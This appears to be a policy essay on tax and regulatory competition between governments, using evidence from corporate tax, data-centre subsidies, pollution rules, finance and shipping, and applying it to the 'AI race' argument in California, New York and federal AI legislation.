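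A government can also tax sales to customers on its territory, wherever the seller is based. Value-added tax works this way. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026) describes token taxes, which are charges on the data that AI models process, and some of these could work the same way. An AI lab can't avoid such a tax by moving its headquarters or servers, only by giving up the customers. However, the lab may pass much of the cost on to customers, and its home government may retaliate.

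### Do countries follow one another's rates?

The average headline tax rate on company profits in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, fell from nearly 50% in the early 1980s to under 35% by 2001 and about 24% in the mid-2020s. Revenue has held up better than rates because governments also removed deductions and profits grew.

*Do countries compete over corporate tax rates?* (Devereux, Lockwood and Redoano, 2008) tested whether competition caused the earlier part of the fall in corporate tax rates. In its account, a multinational company compares headline rates when deciding where to report its profits, and effective marginal rates when deciding how much to invest in each country, so governments can compete over either rate. The effective marginal rate is the tax rate, after deductions, on an investment that only just pays for itself.

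Devereux and colleagues used data on 21 countries from 1982 to 1999 to estimate how each country's tax rates responded to a weighted average of the others' rates. When the others cut their headline rates by 1 percentage point, a country cut its own by about 0.7 points. The response appeared only among countries without capital controls, which are limits on moving money across borders. The researchers attributed almost all of the fall in headline rates to the removal of those controls, which intensified competition.

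A response of 0.7 is large because each country's cut prompts further cuts by the others. If some event makes every country want to cut its rate by 1 point, each country's rate eventually falls by 1/(1 − 0.7), or about 3.3 points. With a response of 0.3, it would fall by only 1.4 points. Overesch and Rincke (2009) found that tax rates adjust slowly, so a lasting change in one country can substantially affect rates everywhere in the long run even if little happens in the first year.

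Tax rates can also fall together without competition. In the 1980s, after reforms in Britain and the United States, many governments came to favour lower rates with fewer deductions. A worldwide recession or a shift in economic thinking could also move many countries in the same direction. The average rate of 20 other countries is nearly the same whichever country is left out, so in a statistical model a shared cause can easily look like a response to neighbours. The finding about capital controls makes a shared cause a less likely explanation, but countries often lifted those controls at about the same time as they adopted other market reforms.

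Later estimates give less support to the idea of a race to the bottom. Some find tax competition mostly within the European Union, where companies can move especially easily. The economists Robert Chirinko and Daniel Wilson studied taxes on capital in 48 US states from 1965 to 2006. When they allowed each state to respond differently to nationwide shocks and to react to other states with a delay, they found that states moved slightly in the opposite direction to other states' tax changes. If they left out either adjustment, states again appeared to follow each other's cuts. They concluded that shared shocks, not competition, explained the long fall in these taxes.

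Competition probably does push down taxes on company profits, at least between closely linked economies, but the estimate of 0.7 is probably high and is not settled. These studies also show only what governments did, not what a government would lose by refusing to match other countries' tax cuts. A finance minister may cut a tax because of an exaggerated fear that companies will leave.

### The 15% global minimum tax

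In October 2021 more than 130 countries agreed that large multinational groups should pay at least 15% tax on their income in each country where they operate (Wolters Kluwer, 2026). Many governments began applying the rule in 2024.

Suppose a group makes $100 million in a country that taxes it at 5%. It is $10 million short of the minimum, and three taxes can recover the difference:

- The country itself can collect it through a domestic top-up tax.
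- If it does not, the country where the parent company is based can collect it under the "income inclusion rule".
- If neither does, other countries where the group operates can collect it under the "undertaxed profits rule".

The low-tax country has little reason to keep its 5% rate, since the company will pay the $10 million anyway, possibly to another government. But the rules exempt an amount of profit based on payroll and physical assets, so a country can still charge less than 15% on some profit from real activity, such as running a data centre.

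The United States, home to most of the frontier labs, obtained an exemption. In June 2025 the G7 governments agreed to exempt corporate groups with American parent companies from the second and third taxes on the grounds that US law already taxes their profits sufficiently, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). Congress then dropped a proposed retaliatory tax on investors from countries that applied the rules to American companies. The wider 147-member group of countries behind the minimum tax approved the exemption in January 2026. The accounting network RSM notes that only the United States qualified at that point.

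The exemption applies to financial years starting in 2026 or later, and American groups must still pay other countries' domestic top-up taxes (EY, 2026). An American AI company therefore pays the minimum on profits it books in a country with such a tax. If it books profits in a country without one, no other foreign government can tax them up to the minimum, and the company faces only the US minimum tax on foreign profits. That tax pools income from different countries, so high taxes in one can offset low taxes in another.

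Companies have largely stayed in the low-tax islands that now charge the global minimum tax. *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?* (Speck, 2026) cites a report that Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda expect large windfalls from the tax, despite earlier concerns that multinationals would leave. Speck also asks whether governments will now compete through tax incentives instead of low rates. They could, because the minimum applies to taxes on profit, so they can still waive sales taxes or give grants.

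### Digital services taxes and American tariffs

Some countries have tried to tax technology companies based on where their customers are. A digital services tax typically takes a few per cent of the revenue large companies earn from a country's users, whether or not the companies have offices there. More than a dozen countries have imposed one, according to Xinhua's *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax* (2026). Most of these taxes cover online advertising, marketplaces and social media, so they fall on Google and Meta much more than on labs that sell subscriptions to AI models.

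Canada's tax was 3% of revenue from Canadian users, backdated to 2022, and the country's parliamentary budget officer expected it to raise C$7.2 billion over five years. The first payments were due on 30 June 2025. On 27 June Trump broke off trade talks because of the tax, and two days later Canada announced its withdrawal of the tax. The talks then resumed.

Canada gave up its digital services tax because it feared losing access to the United States market, which took about three quarters of its exports. An exodus of investment was not the cause, and the companies could not have escaped the tax by moving. Such trade pressure is a different mechanism from tax competition, and basing a tax on where customers are does not protect a country from it. Britain, however, kept its 2% digital services tax in its May 2025 trade deal with the United States.

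On 26 June 2026, Trump threatened an immediate 100% tariff on all goods from any country that imposes a digital services tax. The tariff would override existing trade deals, according to CBS News' *Trump vows immediate 100% tariff if countries levy digital services tax*. About half of the OECD's European members had proposed, announced or introduced such a tax. The threat may be hard to carry out, because the Supreme Court struck down many of Trump's earlier tariffs in February. Countries are also still seeking a common rule. Law360's *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy* reported that countries in the OECD's tax group had asked the organisation to plan further work on one.

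### Tax exemptions for data centres

US states compete for AI investment most openly through data centres. Thirty-eight states offer some form of sales tax exemption on servers and other equipment, according to *Ohio calls time on data-center tax break after cost balloons* (Levy, 2026). Companies with their own AI models are among the main beneficiaries. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft account for much of the American data-centre industry, according to JLARC, the audit commission of Virginia's legislature. JLARC also says that data centres for training AI models can be farther from users than those that handle financial transactions, for example. This gives companies a wider choice of states.

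The exemptions became expensive as the AI boom increased spending on servers. Ohio forecast in 2024 that its exemption would cost $136 million in the 2025 financial year, but Levy reports an actual cost of nearly $1.6 billion for 2025. Texas gives up more than $1 billion a year, according to Cobler and Mahajan (2026) in *Texas losing a billion dollars a year on data center tax break*. Texas has also been slow to check whether companies meet the exemption's conditions. By July 2026 it had audited 20 of the 138 qualifying data centres and found that six did not comply, according to Cobler (2026) in *Texas’ multibillion-dollar sales tax exemption for data centers is growing*.

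The National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes, disputes that these sums are subsidies. It argues that states almost always exempt business equipment from sales tax and that data centres get the same treatment. Even if the exemption is not a subsidy, a state loses revenue when it exempts a data centre that would have been built there anyway.

Virginia has the world's largest concentration of data centres and the most detailed accounts of their tax exemption. The Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026) puts the cost of the exemption at $1.29 billion in the 2024 financial year and $1.94 billion in 2025. Operators reported 2,807 new jobs over the two years, which works out at about $1.15 million of forgone tax per job. The report still estimates that the exemption pays for itself, because the investment should bring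 in $5.3 billion of other state and local taxes over about five years, with about two thirds going to local governments.

The calculation uses JLARC's 2019 estimate that 90% of the investment would not have come to Virginia without the exemption. If the other 10% had come anyway and paid full tax, Virginia would have collected $858 million, compared with a net $2.1 billion under the exemption. But by the same figures, the exemption loses money if more than about 25% of the investment would have come anyway. If half would have, Virginia could have collected $4.3 billion without the exemption. JLARC has since estimated that as much as 100% of the investment depended on the exemption, though it also attributes Northern Virginia's growth to the region's fibre network, cheap energy and nearness to federal customers.

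Even if the 90% estimate is right, Virginia's gain is not a gain to the country, because much of the investment would probably have gone to another state, which may offer its own exemption. States as a group could be giving up billions of dollars in tax revenue to influence the location of buildings that companies would have built somewhere in the United States anyway. This is the problem in Zodrow and Mieszkowski's model, and no common rule stops the states from bidding against one another.

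Some states have nevertheless begun to scale back their data center subsidies. *States Began Scaling Back Expensive Subsidies for Data Centers* (2026), from CBPP, a think tank that favors repeal, found bills to repeal or restrict the subsidies in at least 25 states. Eight states passed such bills, but only Maine repealed all of its subsidies. Leddy (2026), in *States diverge on data center tax incentives*, attributes the pushback mainly to worries about electricity supply, household bills and the environment, along with doubts about whether the incentives bring in revenue.

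| State | Main change in 2025 or 2026 |
|---|---|
| Minnesota | Ended the exemption for data centres' electricity but kept the one for equipment (2025) |
| Maine | Ended subsidies for centres that open from August 2026 |
| Washington | Ended the exemption for replacement servers; the governor later proposed ending the remaining exemption for new centres |
| Alabama | Tightened the time limits on subsidies |
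| Oregon | Paused subsidies while the state studies them |
| Ohio, Illinois, Massachusetts | Governors paused new exemptions |
| Nebraska | Governor barred data centres from the main business incentive programme |
| Virginia | Kept the exemption but added a tax on data centres' electricity |

In Ohio, the fear of losing investment helped to save the sales-tax exemption for data centres in 2025 but did not prevent a pause in new exemptions in 2026. The legislature voted in 2025 to abolish the exemption, but Governor Mike DeWine vetoed the repeal because he wanted to protect technology jobs and construction work, according to News 5 Cleveland's *DeWine halts new sales-tax breaks for data centers*. In May 2026, DeWine paused new exemptions despite warnings from business groups and trade unions that Ohio would lose investment to other states. The cost had soared by then, and campaigners were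 collecting signatures for a ban on large data centres.

Most states have not followed. Bills to cut the subsidies failed in 17 states in 2026, by CBPP's count, and Kentucky created an exemption in 2024 and expanded it in 2025. A tax lawyer quoted by Leddy said that "dozens" of data centres were coming to Kentucky, but the state also has ample electricity and good transport links, so the boom is weak evidence that the exemption attracts investment. It is too early to tell whether the states that cut their subsidies will lose investment. Several of the cuts are temporary or apply only to new projects.

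Some Virginia lawmakers wanted to abolish the tax exemption for data centre equipment, while others feared that heavy taxation would drive the industry out, according to Burke Connection's *$207B Virginia Budget with Landmark Data Center Tax*. They compromised on a tax of 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour on data centres' electricity from July 2026 to June 2028. The tax can raise at most $600 million a year (Wingfield, 2026, *Virginia Preserves Data Center Tax Incentive, Adds New Electricity Consumption Tax*). A centre that draws 100 megawatts around the clock would pay about $9.6 million a year. Virginia still exempts equipment that companies could install elsewhere and taxes the electricity used by data centres already in the state, though a company may consider the tax when it chooses its next site.

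## Regulatory competition in other industries

A government that fears losing investment can loosen its rules as well as cut its taxes. Loosening is harder to measure than a tax cut, because there is no single number for how strict a country's rules are, and officials can inspect less without changing the law. Economists know most about pollution rules, which have applied to thousands of factories for more than fifty years.

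### Pollution rules and where factories go

Until about 2000, most researchers thought that environmental rules hardly affected where companies built. *Dynamics of Regulatory Change* (Vogel and Kagan, 2002) reviewed studies of American states and of countries and found no sign that places with strict rules had more trouble attracting investment. One common explanation was that pollution control is a small cost for most firms.

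Many early studies compared industries or places at a single point in time, which can hide an effect of regulation. A smelter may stay near its ore even if the rules there are strict. Governments may also regulate industries less strictly when they are struggling against imports, so the most tightly regulated industries appear to compete best. Averages across all manufacturing combine factories that could move with others that could not.

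Levinson and Taylor (2008), in *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect*, found another problem with the usual measure of strictness, an industry's spending on pollution control as a share of the value it adds. Suppose the clean half of an industry spends 1% and the dirty half 5%, for an average of 3%. New rules double both figures, and the dirty half moves abroad. The remaining factories spend 2%, so the industry appears to face weaker rules than before, just as imports rise.

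To avoid this, Levinson and Taylor estimated pollution-control costs partly from where dirty industries were concentrated within the United States. They studied American trade with Canada and Mexico in about 130 industries from 1977 to 1986. A 1% rise in these costs increased net imports by 0.4% from Mexico and 0.6% from Canada. For the average industry, the extra net imports caused by rising pollution-control costs equalled about 10% of the total growth in trade, so most of the growth had other causes.

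*The Geographical Leakage of Environmental Regulation* (Curtis, Miao and colleagues, 2026) found larger effects within the United States. From the early 1970s, the Clean Air Act imposed stricter rules on factories in counties where air pollution exceeded a federal limit. Over twenty years, employment at heavily polluting plants in those counties fell by 26% relative to plants elsewhere. Part of that gap comes from growth at the plants elsewhere, because companies with several factories expanded their factories there. Using a model of trade between regions, the paper attributes about 60% of the gap to shrinkage in the regulated counties and 40% to activity that moved.

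The same model implies that the rules raised prices in the affected industries by about 2% and saved about 10,500 lives a year. The rules would have been worth their economic cost even if society valued a life at about $70,000 in 1970 dollars, far below the usual figures. A rule can therefore drive away a lot of business and still do more good than harm.

Curtis and colleagues regard their estimate as a likely upper limit for moves between countries, since a company can shift work to another county more easily than abroad. *The impacts of environmental regulations on competitiveness* (Dechezlepretre and Sato, 2017) reviewed the wider research and found that regulation does harm trade and plant location, especially in industries that use a lot of energy, but that the effect is small compared with general trends in production. The EU's carbon market, which makes power stations and factories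 hold permits for their emissions, cut those emissions by 10% between 2005 and 2012. According to the OECD's *The European Union Emissions Trading System and its economic and environmental impacts*, it had either no significant effect on firms' economic results or a positive one. However, permits were cheap for much of that time, so this was only a mild test of whether regulation harms firms.

### Do governments loosen their rules?

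Governments might loosen rules too much even if few factories would leave, or keep them strict even if many would. The theory of a race to the bottom predicts that a state will relax its enforcement when competing states are more lenient but won't tighten it when they are stricter. *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement* (Konisky, 2007) looked for this pattern in how American states enforced federal pollution laws from 1985 to 2000. It found that states did respond to enforcement in the states they competed with for investment, but not in this lopsided way.

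In *The Environmental Race to the Bottom, Revisited*, Konisky and Woods later examined 35 years of enforcement of federal rules on surface mining and air pollution, and this time found the lopsided pattern. Woods (2021), in *An Environmental Race to the Bottom?*, also found that competition between states helped spread laws that bar state agencies from regulating pollution more strictly than federal law requires. The later enforcement study is more persuasive than the earlier one because it covers a longer period, though the two examine different sets of rules.

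In the enforcement studies, the states applied federal laws that they could not repeal. Those laws set a common minimum written standard, but the states still competed through how strictly they enforced it. A national AI law that left inspections to the states could have the same weakness.

Vogel and Kagan describe another effect that is much harder to detect. A government may decline to pass a stricter rule that its citizens want because it fears the rule would make the country less competitive, even if the fear is unfounded. Political scientists call this regulatory chill. Rising standards don't disprove it, because nobody can observe the rules that the government would have passed without this fear. Regulatory chill matters particularly for AI, because legislators are mostly deciding whether to adopt new rules, not whether to weaken old ones.

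### How large markets pull standards up

Competition for customers can instead make regulation stricter. The political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect, after the state's strict limits on car exhaust. Californians accounted for about one in eight dollars of American consumer spending in 2020, according to WVTF's *The impact of California's environmental regulations ripples across the U.S* (2022), so a large carmaker can hardly ignore them. After redesigning its cars for California, it can often save money by selling the same design elsewhere. It may then want its home government to adopt strict rules too, because they would burden rivals that have not redesigned theirs.

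German carmakers were in this position in the 1980s, as Perkins and Neumayer (2010) describe in *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?* They exported many cars to the United States and already knew how to meet its exhaust limits, which strengthened their government's support for stricter limits across the European Community. Perkins and Neumayer also found that developing countries that exported more cars and parts to countries with strict exhaust standards tended to have stricter standards themselves. This is a correlation, but it is better evidence than earlier studies offered, because those studies combined trade in all goods and from all countries.

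The effect doesn't extend to everything California regulates. Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?*, found that the state had at best a minor influence on how much other states' industries spent on controlling pollution. Much of that spending concerns how factories operate, and Vogel and Kagan explain why rules about this tend not to spread. Buyers can't tell whether steel came from a clean or a dirty furnace, so a foreign producer gains nothing by cleaning up. Within the EU, standards for products rose towards those of the strictest members, while standards for factories often stayed near the lowest level all members could agree on.

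Even a product rule can fail to spread if it is too expensive to meet. When the European Community banned beef from cattle treated with growth hormones, the United States lost an important export market but did not change its own rules.

The legal scholar Anu Bradford extended Vogel's argument to the EU in *The Brussels Effect* (2012). In *Exporting Standards* (2014), she set out the conditions under which one government's rules can become the world's. The government needs a large market, regulators capable of enforcing strict rules, and the will to adopt them. The rules must apply to something that cannot easily leave, such as consumers, rather than something mobile, such as capital. Firms must also find it impractical or too expensive to follow different standards in different markets.

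The last condition depends on costs. Suppose a strict rule adds $50 to the cost of a car, and a carmaker sells a million cars a year in places without the rule. Using the strict design everywhere costs it an extra $50 million a year. If maintaining a second design would cost $80 million, the carmaker uses the strict design worldwide, even if no other government acts. If the rule instead adds $100 per car, the carmaker keeps two designs, and the rule affects only the cars sold where it applies. If compliance costs more than the carmaker earns in the strict market, it leaves that market.

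The two bodies of research are compatible because they concern different ways of avoiding a rule. A company can usually keep its customers if it moves a factory, but it loses them if it refuses to meet a product standard. Similarly, a lab could avoid a rule on how models are trained in a country by training elsewhere, and still sell there. A rule on every model sold in the country is more like an exhaust limit, because a lab would have to comply to sell there, wherever it trained the model.

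A government can also make access to its market depend on how a product was made. The European Community did this with a ban on furs from countries that used leg-hold traps, and won concessions from Canada and, to a lesser extent, the United States. A government with a large market could likewise admit only AI models whose developers had tested them during training, wherever they were trained.

### London, New York and the light touch

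Financial firms can move more easily than factories. A company can list its shares in whichever city suits it, and banks can book trades in derivatives (contracts whose value depends on another asset) almost anywhere. In January 2007, Mayor Michael Bloomberg of New York and Senator Charles Schumer released a report they had commissioned from the consultancy McKinsey. *Sustaining New York's and the US' Global Financial Services Leadership* predicted that New York would stop being the world's financial capital within ten years if nothing changed.

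According to the report, American exchanges' share of new listings, by value, was barely a third of what it had been in 2001, and Europe earned 56% of the world's revenue from derivatives. McKinsey accepted that foreign markets would have grown anyway, but it also blamed lawsuits, immigration limits, complicated regulation and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which had tightened audits after a series of accounting scandals. Much of the evidence for these causes came from interviews and surveys of financial executives, who had an interest in lighter rules.

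London's regulator, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), applied what it called a light touch, based on 11 general principles, according to ThinkAdvisor's *London Calling* (2007). New York Mayor Michael Bloomberg visited its chairman and held up the FSA as an example for Congress, The New York Sun reported in *To Alter U.S. Regulatory Climate, Mayor Eyes Overseas Methods*.

Those who objected that regulation made American markets less competitive won some changes. Later in 2007, American regulators eased the audit rules and stopped making foreign companies that used international accounting standards reconcile their accounts with American ones. They had begun work on both changes before the report appeared. Congress did not replace the American system with one like London's, and the financial crisis soon ruled that out.

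In September 2007, depositors queued to withdraw their savings from the British bank Northern Rock, and a year later the government had to rescue much larger banks, including Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS). In a 2011 report on the failure of RBS, the Financial Services Authority (FSA) admitted serious flaws in its own supervision. Adair Turner, then the FSA's chairman, partly blamed years of pressure from politicians to regulate lightly and protect London's competitive position. Few regulators have acknowledged so directly that the competitiveness objection weakened their work. Parliament abolished the FSA in 2013. In the United States, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010, which tightened the rules for large banks and derivatives.

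The crisis doesn't show that the American rules of 2007 were better, since it began with American mortgages and brought down American banks too. But the report's forecast about New York was wrong. In 2014 the Chinese company Alibaba chose New York for the largest share offering in history at the time. Ten years after the report, New York and London were almost level in the Global Financial Centres Index, a widely used ranking, and New York moved ahead in 2018. Although regulators had taken some of the report's advice, Dodd-Frank added far more regulation than they had removed.

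Five years after the report, Reason's *Regulatory Burdens Threaten New York's Role as a Financial Center* still described much the same complaints. In London, a report covered in *London's status as a world financial centre in doubt* similarly warned of a serious threat from foreign rivals and blamed, among other things, delays at Heathrow airport and knife crime. In 2023, Parliament gave Britain's financial regulators a secondary duty to support growth and the industry's international competitiveness, which restored some of the pressure that Turner had criticised.

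### The supersonic airliner that Congress stopped

In aviation, the argument about competitiveness failed even though the United States was behind its rivals. President John F. Kennedy announced an American supersonic airliner in 1963, a few months after Britain and France had agreed to build Concorde. The Soviet Tu-144 first flew in December 1968 and Concorde in March 1969, before Boeing had built a prototype. President Richard Nixon, Boeing and the trade unions argued that abandoning the project would lose the United States its lead in aviation, along with jobs and exports. Opponents led by Senator William Proxmire objected to the cost, the sonic booms and possible damage to the atmosphere. In March 1971 both houses of Congress voted to end the funding.

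Supporters were right about some of the jobs, since Boeing laid off thousands of people who had worked on the project, but they were wrong about the lead. Airlines outside Britain and France cancelled their options to buy Concorde, and only 14 entered regular service. The Tu-144 carried passengers for about seven months. Boeing sold its slower 747 all over the world, and the European company Airbus eventually caught up with Boeing using subsonic aircraft.

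American regulation helped make the British and French lead in supersonic airliners less valuable. In 1973 the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land, so Concorde could not use its speed on domestic routes. Carmakers can redesign an engine to meet an exhaust limit, but Concorde's makers had no way to eliminate the sonic boom that led to the ban.

This is only a partial precedent for AI rules, because Congress was withholding a subsidy for supersonic airliners, not restricting a private company. The decision also turned out well largely because supersonic travel was a poor business, especially once fuel prices rose. The first state or company to build a much more capable AI system might gain far more than the makers of Concorde did. The case does show that politicians can resist the objection about falling behind even when a rival is already ahead, and that the size of a rival's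 technical lead is a poor guide to its value.

### Ships, flags and ports

Shipping comes closest to a textbook race to the bottom. Every merchant ship must be registered in a country, and it flies that country's flag and falls under its laws on safety, crew and taxes. Many countries accept ships whose owners have no other connection with them. American owners began moving ships to Panama's registry in the 1920s. Liberia opened its own in 1948 and had the world's largest registered fleet within twenty years. Registries like these earn fees from every ship, so they have a reason to attract owners with low taxes and undemanding rules.

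Shipowners told the governments of traditional seafaring countries that high taxes and requirements to hire local crews would drive their fleets away. They were right, and owners now register most of the world's shipping capacity outside their own countries. Governments also yielded to the owners' objections. In 1987, Norway opened a second ship registry with looser crewing rules, and Denmark and Germany soon did the same. Many European governments later replaced the ordinary tax on shipping profits with a much lower one based on ship size.

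Safety standards took a different course because governments found a way to enforce them without controlling the registries. In 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz*, a Liberian-flagged tanker, broke up off France and spilled more than 200,000 tonnes of oil. Four years later, the maritime authorities of 14 European countries began a joint system for inspecting foreign ships in their ports. Inspectors check ships against international safety and pollution conventions and can detain a dangerous one until the owner repairs it. The authorities also publish each flag's record and inspect ships from registries with poor records more often.

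An owner who registers a ship under a lax flag can therefore lose time and money. Other regions adopted similar systems, and Liberia, once a symbol of the problem, is now on the European list of well-performing flags. Better ships and navigation, as well as inspections, have made the seas safer.

An owner can change a ship's flag with some paperwork but can't deliver oil to Rotterdam without entering the port. The United States used its control over port access on its own in 1990, after the *Exxon Valdez* spill in Alaska, when Congress began phasing tankers without double hulls out of American waters. International rules followed two years later. But inspections do little about ships that avoid strict ports, as many of the old tankers carrying sanctioned Russian and Iranian oil do.

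Port inspections did not stop countries from competing over taxes, because a port can detain a ship for a cracked hull but not for its owner's low tax bill. Vogel and Kagan describe a similar contrast in finance. A few leading countries could benefit from a common minimum capital requirement for banks even if no one else joined, and the benefits grew as more countries joined. But the European Community failed to agree on a common tax on interest, because the tax needed many participants and countries that stayed out lost nothing.

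### Applying the precedents to AI

*AI regulation* (Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, 2025) draws on earlier disputes over competition law, privacy, intellectual property and cloud computing to predict how governments will regulate AI. It treats regulation as a game between governments and companies. A government first decides whether to regulate. If it does, companies choose whether to comply with the rules or evade them. The government can tolerate evasion or respond with tougher enforcement, for example by applying its law to conduct abroad. A company that finds the rules too burdensome can leave the market, as Google did in China when it refused to comply with censorship laws. Companies are more likely to comply if evasion is expensive or if they fear it will provoke harsher rules.

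Each government makes these choices while competing with others for AI companies and investment, and the companies can play governments off against one another. Lancieri and colleagues see four possible outcomes:

- Countries keep different rules and accept some evasion.
- Governments agree on common rules, or recognise one another's.
- Companies follow one large market's strict rules everywhere, as in the Brussels effect.
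- Countries insist on their own separate systems, so companies must build different products for each or stay out of some markets.

Cost is the main force pushing countries' AI rules to converge. A company that develops separate models for different countries loses economies of scale, so it has reason to support common rules. Similar pressure worked in competition law, where governments brought their merger reviews closer together because a single country could block a large international merger at great expense to the companies. But that cooperation has weakened as governments have come to care more about industrial policy and self-sufficiency.

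Lancieri and colleagues expect the same concerns to fragment AI regulation. They think governments will insist on controlling their own computing infrastructure and training data, which governments consider strategic, and will cooperate mainly with allies when they benefit from it. They cite China's controls on data and foreign AI systems, and a January 2025 executive order in which Trump withdrew several of the previous administration's AI safety measures. They argue that the order encourages companies to move to the United States and makes it harder for other countries to remain strict.

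They also doubt that the EU can set the global standard for AI. Apple switched to the USB-C charger worldwide after the EU required it, but Apple and Meta delayed or withheld new AI products in Europe, citing legal uncertainty. The EU has since postponed parts of its AI Act, which fits their forecast. Even if countries' rules converged, they might not be strict, because companies might persuade many governments to adopt equally weak ones.

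Their framework identifies the costs that matter but does not measure them, so the forecast is a judgment about politics in 2025. It also does little to distinguish one AI rule from another, though Bradford's last condition suggests that the differences could be large. A lab can switch off a feature in one country fairly cheaply, so a ban on a particular use of AI would probably have little influence elsewhere. Training a separate frontier model for one country would cost far more. If a large market required labs to test a model for dangerous abilities before selling it there, the lab would have the results for every other market too.

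## The race argument in United States AI legislation

California has more AI companies it could lose than any other state, but its legislature was the first to pass a safety bill for frontier models. In 2024 it approved Senate Bill 1047 by 32 votes to 1 in the Senate and 48 to 16 in the Assembly, according to Longterm Wiki's *SB 1047*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. Since then, California and New York have enacted milder laws, while Congress has passed no safety law for frontier models. Opponents of regulation cited the AI race at nearly every step, in both the states and Washington.

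### The veto of SB 1047

SB 1047 would have required developers of very large models to write plans for preventing catastrophes and submit them to the state attorney general, who could hold them liable for harm or imminent threats to public safety. Developers would also have had to be able to switch off models under their control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The blogger thezvi wrote in *Newsom vetoes SB 1047* that this was less onerous than it sounded, since a developer mostly had to have a policy, disclose it and follow it.

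Some opponents objected that the bill would hurt American competitiveness. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote to Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's sponsor, that the bill would weaken America's position as the global leader in technology. Fortune (2024) reported that others argued it could let China take the lead in AI. OpenAI warned of "broad and significant" implications for American competitiveness and national security, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI says California's controversial AI bill will hurt innovation*.

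The other version of the race argument was that the bill might drive AI companies away from California. In its letter to Wiener, OpenAI endorsed a warning from Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic congresswoman from California, that companies might incorporate elsewhere or not release their models in the state. Wiener answered that the bill covered any developer doing business in California, wherever its headquarters were. That scope made the bill, like the state's limits on car exhaust, hard to avoid by moving.

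Besides raising the race, companies objected to the bill's testing requirements and said it endangered start-ups and open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). Lofgren thought the bill focused on hypothetical catastrophes and neglected present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes, a criticism that CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, reported with approval.

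Newsom's veto message did not mention China. He wrote that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, but his main objection was that the bill covered only the largest models and could give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones. Taken literally, that objection supports a broader law. Michigan Public (2024) reported that he also worried about burdening the state's leading companies, and in May he had said that overregulation could put California in a "perilous position". Fear of losing the industry probably contributed to the veto, but it is hard to tell from the message how much.

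### The moratorium that the Senate removed

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed, by one vote, a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Supporters warned that America would otherwise lose the AI race to China (Abiri, 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*). In the Senate, Ted Cruz changed the ban so that states that regulated AI would instead lose federal broadband funding.

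Members of both parties opposed the moratorium, including forty state attorneys general and many Republican governors. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, wanted to protect her state's law against AI imitations of musicians. She negotiated a five-year version with Cruz and then abandoned it. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

Opposition to the moratorium was weaker than that margin suggests, because Cruz and other supporters voted to remove it once they knew they had lost. But the Republicans who defeated it had heard the argument about China for weeks and still put their states' powers first. Many of them were defending laws on children, deepfakes and musicians, so the vote is weak evidence of how they would have treated a bill to regulate frontier labs.

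### What the labs told the White House

Three weeks later the White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, after receiving more than 10,000 public comments. In its comment, OpenAI described "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". It asked for relief from state AI laws and for the freedom to train models on copyrighted work, arguing that the race would effectively be over if Chinese developers had access to such data and Americans did not. Google called AI a "global competition" whose outcome would depend on policy decisions. It also wanted a federal law to override state AI laws, and it complained that export controls burdened American cloud companies.

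Anthropic also wrote about the race but asked for more government involvement. It expected extremely capable systems by late 2026 or 2027, and wanted the government to test models for national security threats and tighten controls on chips.

The labs used the argument in these submissions, but the submissions aren't evidence that it persuaded officials. Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, has said that policymakers who begin by favouring regulation shift their emphasis to beating the Chinese once he brings up China, according to Responsible Statecraft. He has an interest in seeming persuasive, but Steve Scalise, the Republican majority leader in the House, did say that his party would not support meaningful AI regulation because it wanted to preserve American technological dominance.

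The plan told federal agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding money, and to limit funding if those rules might undermine the funding's purpose. It also called for government evaluations of frontier models and for screening of customers who order synthetic DNA, which could help prevent people from misusing AI to make biological weapons. Officials who wanted to win the race still supported some safety work, mostly on dangers they could describe as threats to national security.

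Abiri calls the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race the "Regulation Sacrifice". Abiri argues that this belief rests on three premises: that deregulation produces a lasting lead, that rules would slow companies down considerably, and that racing makes the country safer on balance. Abiri disputes all three. The performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, which suggests that a lead gained by skipping precautions would soon disappear.

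There is less evidence on how much rules burden companies. Abiri cites a federal pilot programme in which 67% of participants said that a framework for managing AI risk had streamlined their work, but that framework was voluntary. Another example is a 15% rise in funding for financial start-ups that entered a "regulatory sandbox", which lets companies try out products under relaxed supervision, but investors may have been responding to the lighter rules. The rapid spread of AI capabilities weakens both sides' arguments, because it makes a lead less valuable but also means that an American safety rule would do less to keep dangerous capabilities out of other hands.

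### The laws that California and New York passed

Newsom commissioned an expert report after his veto, and in September 2025 he signed a new bill by Wiener, SB 53. He said California could protect its communities while its AI industry continued to thrive. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December, after negotiating changes that made it similar to SB 53. She presented the result as a common benchmark for the leading technology states.

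| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Safety plan** | Write, publish and follow one; hire an outside auditor every year | Publish and follow one | Publish and follow one |
| **Dangerous models** | Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban | No ban |
| **Shutdown** | Developer must be able to switch off its models | No requirement | No requirement |
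| **Serious incidents** | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Report within 72 hours |
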